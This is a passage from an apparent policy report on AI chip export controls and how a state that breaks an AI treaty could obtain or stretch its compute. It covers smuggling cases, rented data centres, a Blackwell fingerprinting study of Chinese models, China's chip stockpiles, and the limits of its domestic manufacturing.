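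A country that broke an AI treaty would find it harder than Russia did to get chips this way. Russian weapons use small numbers of common chips, which thousands of distributors sell, while a leading AI model needs thousands of processors from one or two designers. But each AI chip is worth far more to a smuggler, and a great power could pay more intermediaries than Russia did.

### China's AI developers since October 2022

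The October 2022 rules tried to cut off a whole industry. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that the rules covered a chip only if it met several conditions at once, including that it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost the same as its banned chips but had slower connections. The Commerce Department banned those too in 2023. Since then, Washington has at different times blocked and allowed Nvidia's H20 and the more powerful H200, both from the Hopper generation, while Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has remained banned.

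The shortage did not stop Chinese companies from training strong models, partly because some had bought chips early. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had 100 processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, well before the controls. The shortage affected developers more when they tried to serve users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections in the summer of 2025. Moonshot AI apologised for the slow speed of its model Kimi K2 within days of launching it.

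Nobody has a reliable figure for the output that Chinese developers lost. The nearest substitute is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, cited an estimate that the United States had five times China's capacity in AI supercomputers. Export controls cannot explain all of this gap, because American companies have also spent more on data centres.

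#### Smuggling

Smugglers buy restricted chips through companies that look legitimate, ship them to a country where the sale is legal and send them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found recurring features in five American prosecutions, including transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* covers the largest diversion in the table, over which two employees and a contractor of the American server maker Supermicro were charged. Prosecutors allege that the men sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, diverted part of them to China, and set out dummy servers in Supermicro boxes for inspectors to find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade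 Computer's owner in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) covers the Janford Realtor case.

The department made Operation Gatekeeper public in December 2025, the same day President Trump approved H200 sales to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out. By then, a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in the case. Most of the other claims in the table are allegations.

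| Case | Period | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade Computer | 2023–2024 | Over $300 million | False paperwork, transit through Malaysia and Singapore |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 2024–2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | False labels and export documents |
| Supermicro staff | 2024–2025 | Over $510 million | Resale through Southeast Asia, dummy servers |
| Janford Realtor | From 2023 | Hundreds of chips and ten supercomputers | Front company, false shipping documents |

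The three cases with a dollar value add up to just under $1 billion, but the whole trade is clearly larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips passing illegally through Malaysia alone between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Tom's Hardware reports a much higher figure from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts claim to have tracked 1.5 gigawatts of banned AI chips flowing into China. That would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips if each draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Both totals are inferences, not counts of chips inside Chinese data centres.

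Nvidia told Maruccia that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building a data centre from smuggled parts is difficult and risky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the company also dismissed a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through fake data centres. However, a senior American official quoted in The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* said DeepSeek has Blackwell chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how they got there.

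#### Subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad and use them there. American rules require a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but a local firm may own the chips on paper while a Chinese company pays for them or uses most of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security now says its rules always covered such deals, and wants companies that read the rules more narrowly to report their own violations. That suggests officials think some sales went through under the narrower reading.

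There are no good estimates of how many chips Chinese companies obtained in this way. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and concluded that China can still get restricted chips because of gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys large numbers of advanced chips lawfully, so only part of what reaches Chinese companies is leakage.

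Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. A data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia buys the chips legally, and a developer in China sends it work over the internet. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used 32 racks of Blackwell chips belonging to an Indonesian firm. Alibaba and ByteDance, which are among the largest Chinese companies developing AI, have also been training their most advanced models in leased Southeast Asian data centres, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in 3DTested's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

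If a treaty violator rents chips in another country, that country can disconnect it the same day, provided it has the legal power to do so. Smuggled chips stay with the violator after a cut-off. A developer that comes to depend on foreign data centres is therefore more exposed to this penalty than one that relies on smuggled chips.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The United States claimed that power with a rule that the Bureau released on 16 November 2026 and brought into force three days later. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips and servers, and this one extends them to computing power supplied remotely (National Law Review, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if the seller knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing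 performance.

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 Blackwell B200s, which score around 36,000 each. INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips would total about seven times the threshold.

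The threshold of 760 H100s is high compared with the limits in the proposed AI treaties. It is almost 50 times the 16 H100s above which parties to MIRI's draft treaty would have to declare a cluster. At full speed, 760 H100s could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. The rule would stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train a leading model quickly, but it would be too loose to enforce a treaty like MIRI's.

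Splitting the work among several sites does not get round the limit if they operate as one, because the Bureau adds up their capacity. Holland & Knight describe these "linked data centers" as separate sites joined by a network into a single pool. The rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company. Data centres that use their chips only to recommend products or content are exempt if they file a report.

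The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre begins offering this much computing power to Chinese customers, it needs permission to continue, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters have to obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use.

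To counter smuggling, the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that report monthly. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception. It is too early to measure the effects. Much will depend on whether foreign data centres know who their customers really are and whether their governments help. Tom's Hardware reports that China has threatened countermeasures.

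### Traces of banned chips in Chinese models

Four days before the rule came out, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs*. It examined models whose developers had released the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. It found patterns that match Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The patterns in earlier models from the same companies match the Hopper generation of chips.

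The method depends on how training begins. Software first fills the model's weights with random values. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this, draws them with an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip divides this job among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each value ends up in the model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts as 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Each unit runs 2,048 parallel threads, for totals of 270,336, 303,104 and 311,296. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the finding depends entirely on recovering the thread total.

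Training overwrites most of a model's starting values but leaves a few untouched, such as those for words and symbols that never appeared in the training data. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the study, reports that the researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find the ones that reproduced these untouched values.

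The researchers then tested two of the matches on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account, reports that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other eight. An H100 could not reproduce them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed. On a rented GB200, the researchers matched all 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct each time.

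This is strong evidence that someone used a Blackwell chip to create the starting weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The evidence for the other four is weaker because it relies on the calculated pattern alone. A developer could in principle configure AMD's MI300X, which is also under export controls, to produce the same layout. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using further details in the numbers, and consider it very unlikely for the other models.

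The study cannot establish that the same chips were used for the training, since a company could set up a model on one machine and move it to another. It also cannot locate the chips or identify their owner. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, notes that Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwell chips. Renting them there was apparently legal before the November rule. In July 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of both acquiring Blackwell servers and using more of them in Thailand.

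If the developers trained on the same chips that created the weights, the five largest runs would have needed around 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hardware would have cost over $500 million. These estimates depend on guesses about training time and efficiency, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers are not confident in them.

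Outside checks are limited so far. DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results. By mid-November, the published code came with data for only five sets of weights, leaving out two of the six models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The method also works only on models with published weights, and a developer that knows about it could hide the traces by generating the starting values differently. The American official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia expected the company to remove signs of American hardware before release.

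### Did the controls hold China back or build up its industry?

Supporters argue that the controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power. IFP estimated that, with no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because the estimates depend on Chinese demand and on which number format developers use. The evidence of smuggling also shows that nobody has managed to enforce the complete ban that the higher range assumes.

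Chinese developers' own choices support this side better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent had used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024. Two years later, the pattern still largely held among the models DePue's group examined. The latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carried traces of Hopper chips, some of which China could buy legally. Meituan was an exception, and says it trained LongCat-2.0 wholly on AI chips it developed itself. If Chinese chips were already as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, developers would have much less reason to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips.

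Critics reply that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls them a catalyst because fear of losing supplies pushed Chinese laboratories towards more efficient models and local chips. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to almost nothing, although that figure presumably leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

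Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Huawei launched its Ascend chip in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips, and Maruccia reports that the Chinese government has allegedly told companies to stop using foreign processors. But the controls very likely added to the growth by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

The two claims are compatible, since a shortage can slow developers now and give their suppliers a larger market later. The type of control also matters. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that limits on chipmaking machines significantly slowed the growth of China's chip production, while limits on finished chips did not prevent competitive models. That fits the evidence on leakage, because chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than servers and, unlike servers,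 can't be rented over the internet.

### What the cases have in common

A sudden cut-off does the most damage when the target is a single company. ZTE stopped operating within about three weeks and Jinhua within months, because neither could draw on reserves or build new supply routes in time. Huawei was larger and had 16 months to prepare, and its revenue fell sharply only in the second year after the listing. Russia lost supplies quickly but had replaced many of them by the end of 2023. China's AI developers kept training strong models throughout.

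More chips got through when a cut-off lasted longer and when the target had more intermediaries to buy from. ZTE relied on parts from companies that had to obey American law, and it had only three months to find other suppliers. Russia could buy from distributors in several countries that never joined the controls, and China's developers could use resellers, subsidiaries and data centres across Southeast Asia. Governments closed some of these routes, but usually long after companies had begun to use them. For example, the rule on remote access came four years after the first controls on AI chips.

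In these five cases, the targets with the longest warning were also mostly the largest, so we can't separate the effect of the cut-off's speed from that of the target's size. Both would help a great power that broke an AI treaty, because it could draw on a whole economy's reserves and prepare before any supplier knew it was cheating.

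## How long existing chips and machines would last

A violator cut off from new chips and machines would still have those it had already bought, made or smuggled. Chinese companies have spent years stocking up on processors, memory and lithography machines in case export controls tightened, so a cut-off aimed at China would take time to hurt.

### The chips China can use now

Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up every known source of China's chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The author is 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China's share would be about 14 percent.

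| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs, mainly Huawei's | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

More than a third of this computing power is in other countries, where the hosts could disconnect it. That would leave about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The smuggled part may be larger than ChinaTalk estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, which would raise the total inside China to about 2 million.

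Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure for China's share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories add up to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percent, so the two sources roughly agree about those chips.

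ChinaTalk's companion article works backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match offers only limited reassurance, because the calculation assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents.

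If the 20 percent figure is even roughly right, China also has unused computing capacity that suppliers can't cut off. Keeping 40 percent of the chips busy instead of 20 would double their output without any new chips. A government in an AI race could probably achieve part of that increase by taking chips from companies that use them poorly, though chips scattered among many owners and data centres are hard to combine.

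### Hoarded processors and memory

A company can also stockpile the parts of a chip and assemble them later. Huawei did this with dies, the individual processors cut from a finished wafer. It allegedly got more than two million of them from TSMC through front companies. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer it suspected of being an intermediary. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

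Huawei's hoard of TSMC dies lasted at least another year. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025, most of them with dies from TSMC. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C chips since the start of 2024. A 910C contains two dies, so those chips used about 1.9 million dies. Some came from SMIC, but the total suggests that Huawei has used up much of the TSMC hoard. *The Lithography Loophole* predicted that it would run out in 2026.

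Chinese companies hoarded high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too, before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years of production at the 2025 rate. This is one firm's estimate, and Huawei has good reason to hide the size of its stockpile, so the supply could last for much more or less than two years.

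Both hoards let Huawei keep making chips after it lost a supplier. They also show why the scarcest component in a stock limits how useful the rest is.

### Lithography machines

China's stock of DUV machines is harder to exhaust. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026 and that more than 300 are now thought to be running. A study by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban these sales, similarly counted 343 machines imported since 2012, including about 179 in 2024 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. All 343 are immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer lines.

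Those are import estimates, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody knows how many of the machines are working. Outsiders also can't reconstruct the 2024 and 2025 purchases from ASML's accounts. But the numbers are plausible, because ASML sold 260 immersion machines worldwide in those two years, when China was its largest or one of its largest markets. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also describes aggressive Chinese buying. China's share of ASML's system sales has since fallen, from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which is consistent with a rush to stock up.

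Memory makers own many of these machines, but China would need few of them for AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one machine can make up to 2.4 million passes over wafers each year. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV machine has to repeat about a dozen of them two to four times, for a total of roughly 100 passes per wafer. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. A wafer fits about 80 of these dies, so if only 20 percent worked, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers and 10 million passes. Five machines running non-stop could make that many passes in a year, as could about nine at half speed.

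This rough calculation assumes that the rest of the factory keeps working, including the machines that etch, coat and inspect the wafers. It still suggests that a violator could lose most of its lithography machines and have enough left to supply its AI programme, if it made fewer ordinary chips.

### How long AI chips last

Meta published some of the best data on failures after training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. If each of the 220 faults had destroyed a different chip, the cluster would have been losing chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because some chips work again after a restart or repair. But a 54-day run on fairly new hardware can't show how failure rates change with age.

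Large American technology companies mostly spread the cost of their servers over five to six years in their accounts, which is another indication of how long the hardware remains useful. That period reflects when the companies expect replacing a server to be worthwhile, and a state without access to new chips would run its old ones for longer. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still be working after seven years.

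A cut-off would probably raise the failure rate, since the violator could no longer return faulty chips or get help from the manufacturer. Nvidia already refuses to service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. The violator could take parts from broken servers to fix others. ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract chips that have already burned out, but most of the stock is recent, so a loss of 10 percent a year would lower the total only modestly.

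Belfield argues instead that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. A company has to keep buying new generations to stay at the frontier, so cutting it off would soon put it out of contention. China's oldest stock supports this. Chinese companies legally bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips between 2020 and 2022, but ChinaTalk counts them as only 62,000 H100-equivalents, about 2 percent of China's current total.

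Those A100s can do as much work as on the day they arrived. They became a small part of the total because companies and their rivals later bought so many faster chips. Belfield's claim is therefore persuasive for a state that has to keep pace with others, but much weaker for one that only needs a certain amount of computing. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, but *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that this is less of a problem for China because it is adding energy sources ten times faster than the United States.

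The claim does not apply to chipmaking machines. Most of China's DUV machines belong to a series that ASML introduced in 2015, and they can still print 7-nanometre chips. According to CNAS, such machines could last up to 30 years with regular servicing.

### Which shortages come first

The violator would lose its rented computing power first. After that, the order depends on what the violator has in reserve.

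| What suppliers withhold | Without reserves | With reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Expansion stops at once | Expansion continues until the violator has installed its spare chips |
| Memory | Chip assembly stops once the parts on the line run out | Up to two years, if Huawei's reported stockpile is typical |
| Spare parts | A machine stops at the first part nobody can replace | Longer, using other suppliers and old machines |
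| Servicing | First missed service after about six months | Yields reportedly fall after 12 to 18 months |
| New machines | Factory expansion stops when the next delivery fails to arrive | About three years for China's two main memory makers |

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Refusing to sell them more would not affect an AI race that ended within that time. Refusing to maintain the machines they have should hurt sooner. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would reduce both companies' production capacity, though it would also raise memory prices elsewhere.

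The 12 to 18 months come from the same IO+ article, which names no source for them. The closest earlier claim is in the December 2025 CNAS article, which cites an unnamed expert in chip manufacturing as saying that ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. The article concludes that a year without this maintenance would significantly degrade China's DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the six-month interval, citing CNAS. The reported delay therefore seems to rest on one person's account of the service schedule and a guess that yields suffer after two or three missed visits. None of these sources reports measurements from a fab that lost ASML's support.

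Yields would probably fall somewhat without servicing. A chip has dozens of layers that must line up almost perfectly, and Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, a German article on the proposed American ban on servicing, explains that repeated exposures create more chances for misalignment. As an unserviced machine drifts out of adjustment, yields of the 7-nanometre chips used for AI should fall before those of simpler chips.

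A partial cut-off of maintenance has already failed to stop production. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that American companies had ended all on-site and remote maintenance at China's advanced fabs, as the US government required. Dutch and Japanese companies continued to service their own machines there, and the fabs kept expanding and improving their yields. McGuire, who had worked on the controls in government, thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but he did not say how soon they would fail.

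A fab can also lose access to parts but keep servicing, or the reverse. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that the company could still service a limited number of restricted machines in China but could not use American parts on them. Independent suppliers and engineers have filled some of the gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes Chinese fabs getting replacement wafer stages, sensors and optical parts from third parties, some better than the originals. A fab with hundreds of machines could also strip some for parts to keep the rest running.

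Of the measures in the table, only refusing to sell finished chips and cutting off access to rented ones are sure to have an effect within Gan's response window of roughly seven to 12 months. The others would matter in a longer contest, and they would stop the violator from using its own factories to replace the chips it can no longer buy.

### Better algorithms and an ageing stock

A violator's effective compute is its physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so it can grow even as chips wear out. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, receives no new ones, and loses 10 percent of them each year. After two years it has 81,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same work then needs only a ninth of the computing power, so those 81,000 chips can do what 729,000 would have done at the start. The state's effective compute is 7.29 times the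 original.

The effective compute of a stock of chips changes each year by a factor of (1 − *d*) × *g*, where *d* is the share of chips that fail and *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute shrinks only if the state loses more than two-thirds of its chips each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to an annual efficiency gain of 2.8 times, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

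The table applies those rates over two years. A loss of 10 percent a year is close to the upper limit from Meta's data. The 30 percent column is a pessimistic guess for a state that can't get parts or repairs.

| Annual gain from algorithms | 5% of chips lost a year | 10% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 1.8 times | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 times | 7.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
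| 5.3 times | 25 | 23 | 14 |

If China kept only the 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory and lost 10 percent a year, it would have about 1.5 million left after two years. Under the central estimate of algorithmic progress, those could do as much work as 11 million can today. The result depends far more on algorithmic progress than on anything the suppliers control. Tripling the failure rate from 10 to 30 percent cuts effective compute by 40 percent, while moving from the highest to the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress cuts it by almost 90 percent.

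The violator might not achieve the full gain. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a state with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between experiments, training and everyday use. The estimates also measure progress from years when the whole field was getting more chips, and progress could be slower without that growth.

### A fixed target or a lead over rivals

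Whether this growth in effective compute helps the violator depends on its goal. It may want to train a system that requires a certain amount of compute, such as one that can automate most AI research, or it may need to stay ahead of rivals who are still buying chips.

If China were aiming for a fixed level of AI capability, its existing chips would get it much of the way there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, about as many as China has on its own territory. OpenAI used only about half of them for research and training, and a government could use a larger share by taking chips from ordinary customers.

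If 1.8 million H100s could work together at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could repeat the training of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in eight hours. Belfield expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030. At today's efficiency, such a run would occupy the whole stock for almost nine years. But if the state waited two years while its algorithms improved by 2.8 times a year and it lost 10 percent of its chips annually, it could then train an equally capable model in about a year and a half, finishing three and a half years after the cut-off.

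These figures are optimistic, because China's chips are of many types, have many owners and are spread across many places. Huawei's chips may also run slower than their rated speed. Even so, China gets closer to any fixed target every year, and a cut-off can only delay when it reaches that target.

But rivals would reach it sooner. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling while China received no new chips and lost 10 percent of its existing ones each year, the share inside China would fall from 9 percent to less than 3 percent in one year and less than 1 percent in two. If the world's stock only doubled each year, that share would still fall below 2 percent after two years. Better algorithms wouldn't offset this decline as long as China's rivals had them too.

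A race to be first combines the two cases, since the target is fixed but a rival may reach it earlier. Suppose the violator has 1.8 million H100s and its rival has 1.7 million. The rival quadruples its stock every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. The violator doubles its stock every year unless its supply is cut off, in which case its stock stays the same. The table measures each target by how long the violator's original stock would take to reach it, and leaves out chip failures and better algorithms.

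| Size of target | Rival | Violator still buying chips | Violator cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of the original stock | 8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 4 years | 17 months | 23 months | 48 months |

With a cut-off, a violator pursuing the smallest target needs a secret head start of about four months instead of one. For the largest target, it needs about 31 months instead of six. Finding a hidden programme takes 18 months on average in Gan's model, so a four-month head start would be easy to get, while trying for 31 months would be very risky. The cut-off is therefore weakest against a violator that is already close to its target, which is also when cheating is most tempting. The example overstates the cut-off's effect by starting it on the first day, before anyone has caught the violator.

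The violator would still need chips after finishing the training, because it would have to run the new system to get any use out of it, and each additional copy takes more computing power. After two more years of quadrupling, the rival in this example would have 27 million H100s, enough to run 15 times as many copies of a similar system as the violator could.

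## How fast a cut-off state could build its own supply

A supply cut-off hurts the violator only until it can make for itself what it used to buy. China is the hard case because it already produces AI chips, memory and some chipmaking machines. Its progress is difficult to measure because Chinese companies and state media have reasons to exaggerate, and much foreign reporting relies on one or two anonymous sources. The best evidence comes from laboratories that take finished chips apart, but they can only examine products already on sale.

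### Logic chips

SMIC is the only Chinese company making processors in volume at the 7-nanometre level, so Huawei and its domestic rivals all depend on it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

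Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis expected roughly 50,000 in 2025. The bank UBS puts all Chinese capacity at 28 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000. Capacity at 7 nanometres must be smaller than that total, which makes Nikkei's figure more plausible.

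The state newspaper Global Times reports a much larger number from SMIC, 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but this covers everything SMIC makes. It equals about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. If Nikkei is right, less than 4 percent of that total could be used for AI chips.

China reportedly aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that although the company had bought some key machines early, it might not be able to set up production lines that year because it still lacked the supporting equipment.

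Huawei's figure of 1.6 million AI dies for 2026 is a target, not measured output. SMIC would have to make many more dies to replace those Huawei used to get from TSMC.

TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found that SMIC could produce denser circuits using only DUV machines. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for data-centre chips, which are much larger. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the phone chip also remains well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. TSMC, by comparison, now makes 2-nanometre chips.

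Larger chips are more likely to fail because a single defect can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.25 defects per square centimetre, 78 percent of one-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 22 percent of chips six times as large. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be very wasteful for the larger chips used in AI.

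### Making finer chips by repeated exposure

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about *k* × *λ* / *NA*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an *NA* of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Since each line needs a gap of the same width beside it, the pattern can't repeat more often than every 72 nanometres. The tightest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip, which is a trade name and not a measurement, repeats roughly every 40 nanometres.

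A fab gets round this limit by splitting the pattern between two templates. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps, which halves the spacing. Further exposures can narrow the spacing again. Immersion DUV machines can print 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures (TrendForce, 2026).

Each additional pass can spoil chips and so lower the yield. Processing a dozen layers two to four times each, instead of once, adds about 24 passes. If each added pass ruined 2 percent of the chips, only 62 percent would survive all 24, and a 50 percent yield would fall to 31 percent.

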